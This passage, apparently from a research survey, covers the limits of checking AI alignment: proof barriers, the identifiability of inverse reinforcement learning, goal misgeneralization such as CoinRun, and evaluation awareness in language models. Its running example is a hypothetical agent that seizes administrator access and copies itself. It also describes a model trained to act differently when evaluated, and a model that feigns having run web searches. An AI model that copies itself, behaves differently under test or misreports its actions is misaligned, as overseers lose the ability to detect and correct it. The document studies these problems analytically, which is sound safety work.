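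To show that current models can have such policies, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open language model, to output one label when its instructions stated that it was being evaluated and another when they stated that it was deployed. On new prompts with the original instructions, it chose the correct label every time. When he reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the model gave the intended label in only 459 of 2,880 cases (15.9%). It gave no valid label in about two thirds of the cases, and in 959 of the remaining 960 it chose the label for evaluation.

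Santos-Grueiro subtracts the 15.9% from 100% and reports a "policy risk gap" of about 0.84 between explicit and reworded evaluation instructions. However, the 15.9% also includes the cases in which the instructions indicated deployment. In the 1,440 cases with reworded evaluation instructions, the model gave the intended label 458 times, or 32%, so the gap by his definition is about 0.68. All the errors in those cases were invalid outputs, not switches to the deployment label.

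The deployment behaviour appeared in only one of the 2,880 cases with reworded instructions, which is the more worrying result for a tester. Someone who didn't know the original wording could have run many tests and almost never seen it. The experiment shows that a small model can learn such a policy, but it isn't evidence that such policies develop without deliberate training.

Santos-Grueiro recommends recording a model's internal activations as well as its outputs, since two policies that act alike in tests may still compute their actions differently. He doesn't claim that current methods for interpreting activations can give guarantees. A proof is another kind of white-box evidence. If a proof covers every wording of the instructions, the theorem doesn't apply to it, because those wordings include the one that triggers the other behaviour.

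### Limits on proof

Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that no verification procedure can be sound, complete and tractable when alignment concerns an unlimited range of inputs. A sound procedure never certifies a misaligned system, a complete one certifies every aligned system, and a tractable one has a running time that grows only polynomially with the size of the system. Agarwal gives two arguments, one from computational complexity and one from the number of queries.

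Katz and colleagues proved that checking a ReLU network against a linear requirement is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution, here a counterexample, is quick to check. It is NP-complete if, in addition, a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Networks can express such problems because their nodes can act as logic gates. If x and y are each 0 or 1, then 1 − x computes "not x" and ReLU(x + y − 1) computes "x and y". Finding an input that produces a certain output can therefore be as hard as finding values that make a logical formula true. No verifier is fast on all networks unless P = NP, meaning that every problem with quickly checkable solutions is also quick to solve.

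Rice's theorem, from 1953, applies to programs with unlimited memory. It states that if some programs have a certain property and others don't, and the property depends only on what a program computes, then no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. To see why, suppose a variant of the server agent follows policy A up to a load of 0.9. Above that, it runs some other program Q and requests the administrator account only if Q finishes. This agent can request the account if and only if Q finishes, so a method that could always predict such requests could also determine whether any given program finishes. That is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can solve. Agarwal applies Rice's theorem only to kinds of transformer that can carry out any computation, and notes that deployed language models don't strictly qualify because they have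 fixed context windows and limited numerical precision.

Both results concern methods that must work on every system. A verifier can still succeed on a particular system, as Reluplex did with the collision-avoidance networks, and developers can choose to build systems that their tools can verify. But a developer who trains a large model first and looks for a proof afterwards has no guarantee of finding one in a reasonable time.

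Agarwal's query-counting argument starts from the premise that a tractable verifier can run the system on only finitely many inputs. For any finite set of inputs, there is an aligned system and a misaligned one that agree on all of them. The verifier must give both the same verdict, so if it is sound, it has to reject the aligned system too. This repeats the agreement argument and is correct for a black-box verifier. But Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that takes the system itself as input. If it can read the system's parameters, it can give different verdicts on two systems that agree on every query.

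In the paper's own example, a system has a single parameter θ and outputs 1 when its input x, a number from 0 to 1, exceeds θ. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. The systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 behave identically except on inputs between those two values, so a tester who makes no query there can't tell them apart. A white-box verifier can read θ and compare it with 0.05. This check takes one step and is always correct, so it is a sound, complete and tractable procedure for this class of systems.

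Even a black-box tester can settle every case here except θ = 0.05 with one query, at x = 0.05. An output of 1 shows that θ is below 0.05, and an output of 0 shows that it is at least 0.05. Agarwal proves that a tester with n queries must wrongly reject a range of aligned systems at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide. But the proof places the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems after the tester has chosen the queries, and testers usually know the requirement in advance.

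Agarwal also claims that the two barriers are independent, and that the query-counting barrier would remain even if P = NP. That can't be right for white-box verifiers. If P = NP, a fast algorithm could read a ReLU network's weights and decide whether any input in a given box violates a linear requirement. It would be sound, complete and tractable for requirements that no finite set of queries can settle. So if the half-page query-counting argument applied to white-box verifiers, it would also prove that P ≠ NP.

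The paper's experiment used interval bound propagation to check whether a network with two inputs and 32 hidden nodes had an output of at least 0.5 everywhere in a certain square. The method certified smaller squares covering up to 49% of the area, but was inconclusive for those covering 64% or more. Agarwal presents this as confirmation of the theory, but the certified part contains infinitely many points, which a method limited to finitely many queries could never have covered. The inconclusive results may be due to the inaccuracy of the intervals, or the network may violate the requirement somewhere, since it was only 95% accurate on a grid of test points. An exact method could easily determine whether it does, because each hidden node divides the plane along a line, 32 lines create at most 529 regions, and the network is linear in each.

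The query-counting argument therefore limits auditors who can only send inputs to a system and read its replies, while a developer with access to the weights faces only the complexity barrier. But Agarwal assumes in both arguments that alignment can be scored from a system's input-output function alone, and there is no agreed way to score goal pursuit like that. Proving exactly when policy B requests the administrator account would still not show whether its goal was to repair the server or copy itself, because the same requests can fit many different reward functions.

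## Why behaviour does not settle which reward an agent pursues

Reinforcement learning looks for a policy that scores well on a given reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards, from an agent's behaviour to a reward function that explains it, but many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, even with unlimited data. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) sets out the problem for an agent that behaves optimally in a known Markov decision process. Engineers use the method when a task is easier to demonstrate than to score, and researchers use it to study what motivates animals. An overseer might hope to use it on an AI system, to check whether the reward that explains its behaviour is the intended one.

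### Two agents that act alike

Suppose two versions of the server agent have a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and ignore the load. The task agent gets a reward of 1 for every step in Done and 0 everywhere else. The copying agent has the same reward, except that it also gets 1.2 for every step in Copy. Both states are permanent, so an agent that reaches Done collects a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Reaching Copy is worth 12 to the copying agent. Each extra step on the way multiplies these totals by 0.9.

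| Extra waiting steps for the administrator account | Ordinary account, then Done | Administrator account, then Done | Administrator account, then Copy (copying agent only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.9² × 10 = 8.10 | 0.9⁴ × 10 = 6.56 | 0.9⁴ × 12 = 7.87 |
| One | 0.9² × 10 = 8.10 | 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29 | 0.9³ × 12 = 8.75 |

With two waiting steps, both agents request the ordinary account and finish the task, so their trajectories are identical. With one waiting step, the copying agent requests the administrator account and copies itself. If an overloaded server skipped one of the waiting steps whenever the load passed 0.9, a copying agent that planned for this would follow policy B.

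Their complete policies differ even with two waiting steps. From the administrator account, the task agent would go to Done and the copying agent would go to Copy, but neither agent ever reaches that account. A tester who could start the agents there would see the difference in a single run, but would have to think of trying it.

### Units and constants

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that when rewards depend only on the state, multiplying them all by the same positive number or adding the same constant to each never changes which policies are optimal. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

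Adding a constant to the reward makes no difference because every trajectory in their model goes on forever and collects the same total bonus. An extra 1 per step adds 10 to every route on the server. If rewards stopped accumulating at Off, the bonus would give the agent a reason to keep running, so even this equivalence depends on the environment model.

A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so no observation can rule it out. Amin and Singh therefore require a method to identify the reward only when the agent isn't indifferent between all states.

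### One environment or many

The task agent and the copying agent differ in more than units. Ng and Russell showed exactly which rewards fit an observed policy π in a single environment. Let R list the reward of each state, P_π the transition probabilities under π, and P_a the probabilities when the agent takes action a in every state. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0,

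where I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the list of values that the agent gets from each state by following π. The condition states that the agent can't do better anywhere by taking a different action once and then returning to π.

These inequalities are linear in R, and usually a whole region of possible rewards satisfies them. An observer who sees only trajectories learns even less, because trajectories don't show what the policy does in unvisited states. Suppose the observer knows that Done is worth 1 per step and everything else except Copy is worth 0. If administrator access takes two extra steps and the agent prefers the ordinary account, the observer learns only that Copy is worth at most 1/0.9², or about 1.23.

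Early methods picked one reward from the region by a rule of thumb, such as preferring one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin. This adds no new evidence about the agent. Amin and Singh propose changing the environment and observing the agent again. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It might care only about x, or it might also get a smaller reward at another square, y. Moving the walls shows that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four steps away.

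The same approach works on the server. If an agent still requests the ordinary account when the wait is only one step, Copy is worth at most 1.11. If it still requests that account when there is no wait, Copy is worth at most 1. If it switches accounts when the wait falls from two steps to one, and then copies itself, Copy is worth between 1.11 and 1.23.

An experimenter who can impose any transition probabilities can identify the reward as precisely as they like, up to units and constants. Amin and Singh give a procedure with two stages:

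1. Pair up the states and let the agent either stay in one state of a pair or move to the other. Its choices eliminate half the candidates for the best state in each experiment. Repeat this to find the best state, and use the same method to find the worst.
2. In each remaining state, let the agent choose between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and the best state otherwise. Adjust α until the agent is indifferent, which shows where the state lies on the scale from worst to best.

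Each experiment can test many states at once, so the number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 1,000 states and an accuracy of 0.01, 27 experiments are enough.

Real experimenters have less control. Amin and Singh also simulated an agent in 10-by-10 mazes where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The experimenter could only move walls. Of 1,300 methods that estimated the squares' values from the agent's behaviour in a single maze, even the best was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square.

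The procedure assumes that the agent is optimal in every environment and has the same reward throughout. The agent must also be able to respond when the environment changes. A trained network whose only input is the load would request the same account whether the wait was one step or two, because its input would be the same. The procedure suits an agent that replans or retrains for each environment, as long as it doesn't recognise the experiment and act differently as a result.

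### What different kinds of evidence leave open

More ambiguity appears if the reward can also depend on the action and the next state. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogue the changes to such a reward that different kinds of evidence can't detect. The best known is potential shaping. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, and replace the reward R₁ with

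R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along a trajectory, the reward added for entering each state cancels the reward subtracted for leaving it one step later. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. This amount is the same for every trajectory from s₀, so the agent's choices don't change.

For example, let Φ be 5 for the administrator account and 0 for every other state. The task agent now receives 4.5 on obtaining the account and loses 5 on leaving it. The loss comes one step later, so it is discounted to 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and cancels the gain. As long as γ is 0.9, the agent makes the same choices as before, and no rewiring of the server will reveal a difference, even though someone who read the new reward function might conclude that the agent wanted administrator access for its own sake. Amin and Singh avoid this ambiguity because, when a reward can depend only on the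 current state, adding a constant is the only shaping that leaves the agent's choices unchanged in every environment.

A second kind of change redistributes each action's reward among the possible next states without changing its expected value. If a request succeeds nine times in ten, only the average reward over successes and failures affects the agent's choice. A transition that never happens can have any reward.

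How much an observer can learn also depends on how the agent makes mistakes. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the value of taking a and acting optimally afterwards, and β sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. With two waiting steps and β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational task agent requests the ordinary account about 82% of the time, and a copying agent about 56%. An observer who knew β could tell them apart at Start without changing the server. Optimal agents reveal less because their choices show which action is best but not by how much.

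Skalse and colleagues determined what remains unknown with unlimited data from a single environment:

| Evidence | What it leaves undetermined |
|---|---|
| Trajectories of an optimal agent | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in the states it visits; rewards elsewhere are almost free |
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Action probabilities of a Boltzmann-rational agent in every state | Potential shaping, and changes that keep expected rewards the same |
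| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same Φ for every starting state, and rewards for unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | Only the rewards for impossible transitions |

The last two rows concern judgments about which of two trajectories is better. Errors in these judgments are more likely when the trajectories are close in value. Comparisons of fragments give the most information about the reward because a fragment can be a single transition. An overseer could get such comparisons from an AI system only by asking it, and would have to assume that its answers reflect the reward it acts on.

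More recent work finds similar limits. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the potential-shaping result to more general sets of states and actions, for a related model of noisy behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes two conventions, one from econometrics and one from machine learning, for choosing a single reward from those consistent with the behaviour, but neither can show which reward the agent has.

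This ambiguity matters when the environment changes, but not if the observer only wants to reproduce good behaviour in the same environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that the evidence in the first three rows can leave the reward completely unconstrained for actions whose transition probabilities change. On the original server, for instance, an ordinary account never leads to Copy, so the learned reward for that transition is arbitrary. If an engineer changed the server to allow it, the learned reward could not be used to predict what the agent would do. Evidence from several environments can help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, cites a 2022 proof that a learned reward will transfer if the transition matrices of the observed environments are linearly independent, even if the reward isn't fully identified.

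### Planners and rewards

All these results assume a known rule that leads from the agent's reward to its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They represent the rule as a planner p, a function that takes a reward R and returns a policy. The planner includes all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer who knows the complete policy π has to find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

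Without restrictions on the planner, any reward fits any policy, because one possible planner returns π whatever the reward is. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three degenerate pairs that fit every policy:

- **An indifferent planner with a reward of zero.** The planner always returns π, so it does so when the reward is zero. On this account, policy A requests the ordinary account without wanting anything. Block's lookup table would be a planner of this kind.
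- **A greedy planner with a reward for following π.** Let R_π be 1 when the agent takes the action that π prescribes and 0 otherwise. The greedy planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, which is always the one in π. Policy A now requests the ordinary account because it values the request itself.
- **An anti-greedy planner with the opposite reward.** This planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. Under −R_π, the action in π scores −1 and the others score 0, so the planner again follows π. Policy A now hates requesting the ordinary account and always does what it hates most.

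The third construction works for any explanation of a policy π as a planner p applied to a reward R. Let −p be the planner that does for each reward what p would do for its negative. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. If a policy fits an agent that competently pursues Done, it also fits one that detests Done and is consistently bad at avoiding it. Observing the agent in more environments doesn't help, because the observer already knows the whole policy, which covers every environment if the environment is treated as part of the state.

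A preference for simpler explanations does not rule these out, although most people would find them contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Running the planner on the reward generates the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. A few extra lines of code can turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs, so all three are close to the minimum complexity. Changing (p, R) to (−p, −R) also takes only a few lines, so simplicity hardly distinguishes a reward from its opposite.

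They also argue that the explanation people would consider reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones. For a human, it would have to state the exact size of each bias and explain why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This claim is a conjecture, and it is less convincing for an AI system with a simple, explicit reward and search procedure. Even for such a system, the degenerate explanations would be about as simple as the reasonable one.

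Two explanations that are about equally simple can still differ greatly in probability. The usual simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program, so ten bits change the odds by a factor of about a thousand. The programming language determines whether the reward or its opposite needs the extra bits, and there is no agreed way to choose a language.

Critics have also objected that the same argument would apply to laws of nature, which scientists do find by looking for simple explanations. One could split the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions in equally degenerate ways, for example with a single law that lists everything that happens. One possible response is that the shortest program for a policy may contain a recognisable search for high-reward outcomes, even if the whole program is the "planner" in a degenerate pair. Researchers might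 then find the structure by looking for the simplest program, but someone would still have to decide which part of it counts as the goal. They can also look for such a structure in an AI system's network, which is white-box evidence that a policy table doesn't provide.

All the planner-reward pairs predict the same behaviour, so an overseer who knew the whole policy and cared only about behaviour could ignore the differences between them. The differences matter when the overseer uses an inferred reward to predict what the agent will do in untested conditions. They also matter if a specification is meant to forbid pursuing a goal G, because the same policy pursues G under some pairs but not others. The specification would therefore have to state which planners count.

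### Assumptions about rationality

People routinely judge what others want and when they have made mistakes, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about rationality that they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that an observer given a few of them could infer the rest from data.

When the standard assumptions are true, an observer can learn a good deal about an agent's reward from its behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that if an agent is Boltzmann-rational, an observer with unlimited data on its behaviour in one environment can correctly rank all policies in that environment by the agent's reward. If the agent is optimal, the observer can identify the best policies but usually can't rank the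 others.

The same work shows that an observer who wrongly assumes perfect optimality has no guarantee, however small the agent's departure from it. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality still finds the right optimal policies if the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. But the observer ranks all policies correctly only if the agent is Boltzmann-rational, although the observer can be wrong about β.

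Errors in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can be much worse. Skalse and Abate measure the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. They prove that an arbitrarily small error in either can lead to a difference of about 0.5, at which point the two rewards have almost nothing in common. Potential shaping explains why this is true for the discount factor. Suppose an observer learns a shaped reward under γ₁, but the correct discount factor is γ₂. The added term can be rewritten as

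γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′).

The part in square brackets does not change which behaviour is optimal under γ₂. The rest is a bonus for entering s′, which can be made as large as one likes by increasing Φ, however close γ₁ and γ₂ are. In the earlier example, where Φ = 5 for the administrator account, lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.5 leaves a bonus of 0.4 × 5 = 2 for obtaining the account. The administrator route to Done is then worth 0.625 and the ordinary route 0.5, so an agent with this reward would request administrator access.

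These are worst cases, and a learning method biased towards small rewards would probably avoid the most extreme ones. Skalse and Abate also prove that small errors in the observed policy can cause large errors in the inferred reward. They note, however, that their proof relies on rewards very close to zero, which an observer could reasonably exclude.

Smaller errors about the discount factor γ can also mislead an observer. With two waiting steps, an agent that requests the ordinary account values Copy at no more than 1/γ². An observer who assumed γ = 0.9 would put this limit at about 1.23 and rule out a value of 1.5. If the agent's discount factor were actually 0.8, the limit would be about 1.56, so the agent could value Copy at 1.5 and still request the ordinary account.

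People may not have a constant discount factor. Many behavioural studies suggest they discount hyperbolically, so that a reward t steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + kt) for some constant k. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step later has a reward of 30. With k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the outset, so the person joins. Once they have joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home. Their preferences change with time, so it is unclear which policy is best for them. In general, the behaviour of such agents doesn't contain enough information to identify the correct optimal policy.

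### What competence reveals

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal from its policy and a model of its environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) instead infers the environment model from the agent's policy and goals. It proves that if an agent is good enough at a wide range of goals, its choices reveal how its environment works.

The theorem concerns an agent that receives a goal as part of its input. A basic goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can be combined into sequences and into either-or choices. The depth n of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The theorem makes these assumptions:

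- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities don't change.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, and observes the state fully.
- The agent's choices are deterministic.
- For every goal of depth up to n, where n is greater than 1, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. From the agent's policy alone, an observer can compute an estimate P̂ that satisfies

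|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof uses either-or goals. The original server doesn't meet the proof's assumptions, because Done, Off, Copy and Lock are permanent. This example therefore uses a version that resets after each run and in which administrator requests succeed with probability 0.7. An observer lets the agent either start with one action and then try to have at most k of its next 100 requests succeed, or start with a different action and try to have more than k succeed. The agent's first action shows which option it has chosen. A competent agent chooses the likelier option, so its choice switches near k = 70 as k increases. Dividing 70 by 100 gives the observer an estimate of the success probability.

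For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 at n = 100 and about 0.024 at n = 1,000. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is one in a thousand, the error bound at n = 100 is nearly five in a thousand, so an agent can be generally competent without knowing about a rare and dangerous transition. There is no guarantee for agents that are good only at goals for the very next step, because Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.

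They also tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. It recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, even though the agents violated the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals. The error fell as the agents became able to handle deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to environments the agent only partly observes and, if δ is less than 1/2, to agents that choose at random. It also shows that competence at a smaller set of goals, each with only two alternatives, is enough.

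This is useful evidence about what an agent can do. Without access to the agent's parameters, an overseer could learn that its policy encodes how administrator access leads to Copy. But the method doesn't show what the agent wants, because the overseer supplies the goal with every query. If the task agent and the copying agent could carry out assigned goals equally well, both would reveal the same facts about the server. The theorem doesn't cover what either agent would do without an assigned goal, or whether it uses the encoded information to plan.

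An agent can succeed perfectly at its assigned goals and still pursue other aims, because a goal such as "eventually reach Done" doesn't restrict what the agent does on the way. For example, an agent on a server where it could copy itself before finishing the task could do both every time and still meet the theorem's standard with δ = 0.

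## Trained systems that agree in testing and differ elsewhere

The task agent and the copying agent are hypothetical, but training can produce agents that differ in the same way. When a trained system does well in tests and badly elsewhere, it may be incompetent in unfamiliar conditions. It may be responding to a cue that its designers didn't intend, such as the layout of a test prompt. Or it may be as competent as before but pursuing a different goal. These causes call for different remedies and are often hard to tell apart.

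### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its capabilities in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. Its best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only thing that earns points. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

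Reaching the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward did not favor either. This resembles the ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, except that here the designers knew the exact reward because they had written it.

The agent's skill at avoiding obstacles rules out simple incompetence. Langosco and colleagues distinguish a goal from a habit by comparing two explanations of an agent's trajectories, first that it is optimising some reward and second that it is running a fixed policy with no goal. They define an agent as misgeneralizing if it earns little reward in the new environment and its trajectories there are, on average, more probable under the first explanation. They calculated this in a small grid world. For CoinRun, they proposed a likely goal and checked it against the agent's behaviour.

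The basic CoinRun result fits both "move right" and "move to the tall wall" as the agent's goal, though further experiments favoured "move right". But the agent had two components, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that predicted future reward. The actor had learned to go in a direction, while the critic had learned to value a location. CoinRun therefore shows a different goal in the behavioural sense, but it does not show a single goal that someone could find inside the network.

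Whether a goal is wrong can also depend on a question that training left open. In another experiment, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Choosing the gem was a mistake only if the designers cared about shape rather than colour.

Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels made the CoinRun agent much more likely to go for it. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) later studied more complicated training histories, in which agents learned one or more tasks in turn. It used over 100 training sequences and over 250 unfamiliar environments, and found that salient features helped determine how the agents behaved.

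### Choosing training levels by regret

A distinguishing level is one that separates the intended goal from a proxy, such as a level with the coin halfway along. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues asked how rare these levels can be before training fails, and whether a training method can find them without knowing the proxy in advance.

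The method uses regret, the difference between what the best policy would earn in a run and what a given policy earns. Suppose the server agent's designers reward only Done, and administrator access takes one extra waiting step in 1% of training runs and two in the rest. A copying agent that can see the wait in advance behaves perfectly in 99% of runs. In the other 1%, it copies itself and forgoes the 8.10 it could have earned with the ordinary account. Its average loss is only 0.081, or 1% of the best possible score, so a training process that allows a 1% shortfall could produce this agent. An adversary that selected the runs with the highest regret would choose the one-step wait every time, and the copying agent would then earn nothing.

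Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved two general results along these lines, with total rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

- If the share of distinguishing levels is no more than ε, some policy within ε of the best average training score pursues the proxy wherever it can after training.
- If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, the policy scores within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the levels.

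The guarantee holds because the policy observes which level it is in, so a perfect policy has no regret in any level. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε in every level, including the rare ones. The first result shows that a bad policy can pass, but not that training will find it.

This often happened in experiments with three maze games. In two of them, a mouse looked for cheese, which was usually in a corner in one game and on a dish in the other. In the third, it collected keys to open chests. Ordinary training, which draws levels at random from a fixed mixture, taught the intended goal only when enough levels distinguished it from the proxy, about 10% in the corner and chest games and about 1% in the dish game. With fewer of these levels, the agents missed the intended goal but did well at the proxy, so poor navigation alone doesn't explain their failures.

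The regret-based methods stored levels in which the agent seemed to do badly and trained on those more often. In the corner game, every version worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The strongest version also made small edits to stored levels and calculated the best possible score exactly. It worked in all three games at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

The exact calculation required a program that could solve each game, which designers of more realistic systems wouldn't have. When the same method estimated the best score from the agent's own past attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in the chest game. The agent rarely earned a high score in the distinguishing levels by chance, so the method underestimated how far the agent's score fell below the best possible one. If the training mixture had no distinguishing levels, the method could succeed only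 if its edits created some.

### Whether language models recognise tests

For a language model, two environments can differ just because one of them is a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being evaluated. Santos-Grueiro had to train a model to behave differently in tests, but other researchers have looked for signs of this in models without that training.

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked 37 open models with up to 32 billion parameters to classify conversations as tests or real use. They scored each model by the probability that it rates a random test as more likely to be a test than a random real conversation, so guessing scores 0.5. Twenty-four models did better than chance, and the best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Training a model to follow instructions raised its score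 by 0.05 to 0.17, while a tenfold increase in size raised it by only about 0.07.

Much of this ability came from recognising the format. On prompts whose format varied independently of their purpose, the best score fell to 0.622. Two models that had previously done fairly well labelled nearly every prompt in benchmark format as a test, including those from ordinary use.

The models' behaviour did change, but not in line with the usual worry that models are careful in tests and careless in use. When one 8-billion-parameter model was given 2,587 requests in two versions, it firmly refused 16.5% of those described as real and 10.7% of those described as hypothetical. Most of the drop in refusals was offset by more ambiguous answers, and its compliance rate barely changed. The researchers also gave 35 models a set of harmful requests. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests,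 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when it described the situation as real. If anything, these averages count against Nayan and colleagues' warning that benchmarks overstate how safely models behave in use. The models responded to an unintended cue, but there is no sign of a hidden goal in these results.

A model could also recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, gave six open models 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the wording suggested a real user or an evaluator. For each model, they averaged the differences in internal activations between the paired prompts to get a direction in activation space. The positions of new prompts along this direction separated benchmark questions from ordinary conversations with a score above 0.7 in every model,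 at the layer where it worked best. The benchmark questions also differed from the conversations in topic, style and length, which may account for some of the separation.

At least 93.9% of each model's responses did not mention being tested, and the internal signal hardly predicted which ones did. Reading a model's output is therefore a poor way to find out whether it has recognised a test. When Heidari and colleagues pushed activations towards the evaluation side, the models mentioned being tested more often, but the experiment did not measure whether they behaved less safely.

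Nayan and colleagues measured this in one model, Llama 3.1 8B. Pushing its activations along a similar direction changed the success rate of harmful requests by up to 7.5 percentage points, while random directions had no such effect. The model became safer when they pushed it towards "deployment" and less safe when they pushed it towards "evaluation", whereas a model hiding its intentions from evaluators would do the opposite. So the information that a conditional policy would need is present in these models and can affect what they do, but this result doesn't show them using it to deceive evaluators.

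### Tests built from real conversations

One remedy is to make tests look like real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They counted how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and compared this with how often each kind occurred after release.

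They measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2, using other copies of the model to judge its conversations and its written reasoning:

| Measure | Real use | Conventional alignment tests |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model classifies the conversation as a test | 5.38% | At least 98.9% |
| The model's reasoning mentions that it is being tested for alignment | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% |
| The model reasons about how its work is overseen | 0.12% | 62% to 76% |

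All three rates in the simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. The simulation largely removes the cues that let a system recognise conventional tests. Santos-Grueiro's limit implies that the less a system's input reveals about whether it is being tested, the less its behaviour can differ between testing and use.

When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, its forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors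 to differences between the simulated software environment and the real one, so this error doesn't suggest that the model had recognised the test or was hiding a goal.

Agents are harder to simulate because what they do next depends on files, websites and other programs. In a trial with coding agents, the researchers used a language model to imitate the tools' responses. When this model had access to the original code and records of past tool use, its imitation was good enough that a second model, asked to pick out the real run, chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time.

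Realistic tests can still miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Old conversations also can't show what a model will do with abilities that earlier models lacked. Similarly, tests based on ordinary use can't show whether a model would seek power if ordinary use never offers it any. Even a perfectly realistic test can't distinguish two goals that lead to the same behaviour in ordinary use. The CoinRun agent would have passed any test with the coin in its usual place, however realistic the test was.

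### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A coding model might write honest reports because its developers want honesty, or because it expects the automated grader that scores its work to reward honesty. As long as the developers and the grader favour the same behaviour, the two motives look the same from outside. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to separate them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what a model believes about its grader. They define reward-seeking as how much such beliefs affect the model's behaviour.

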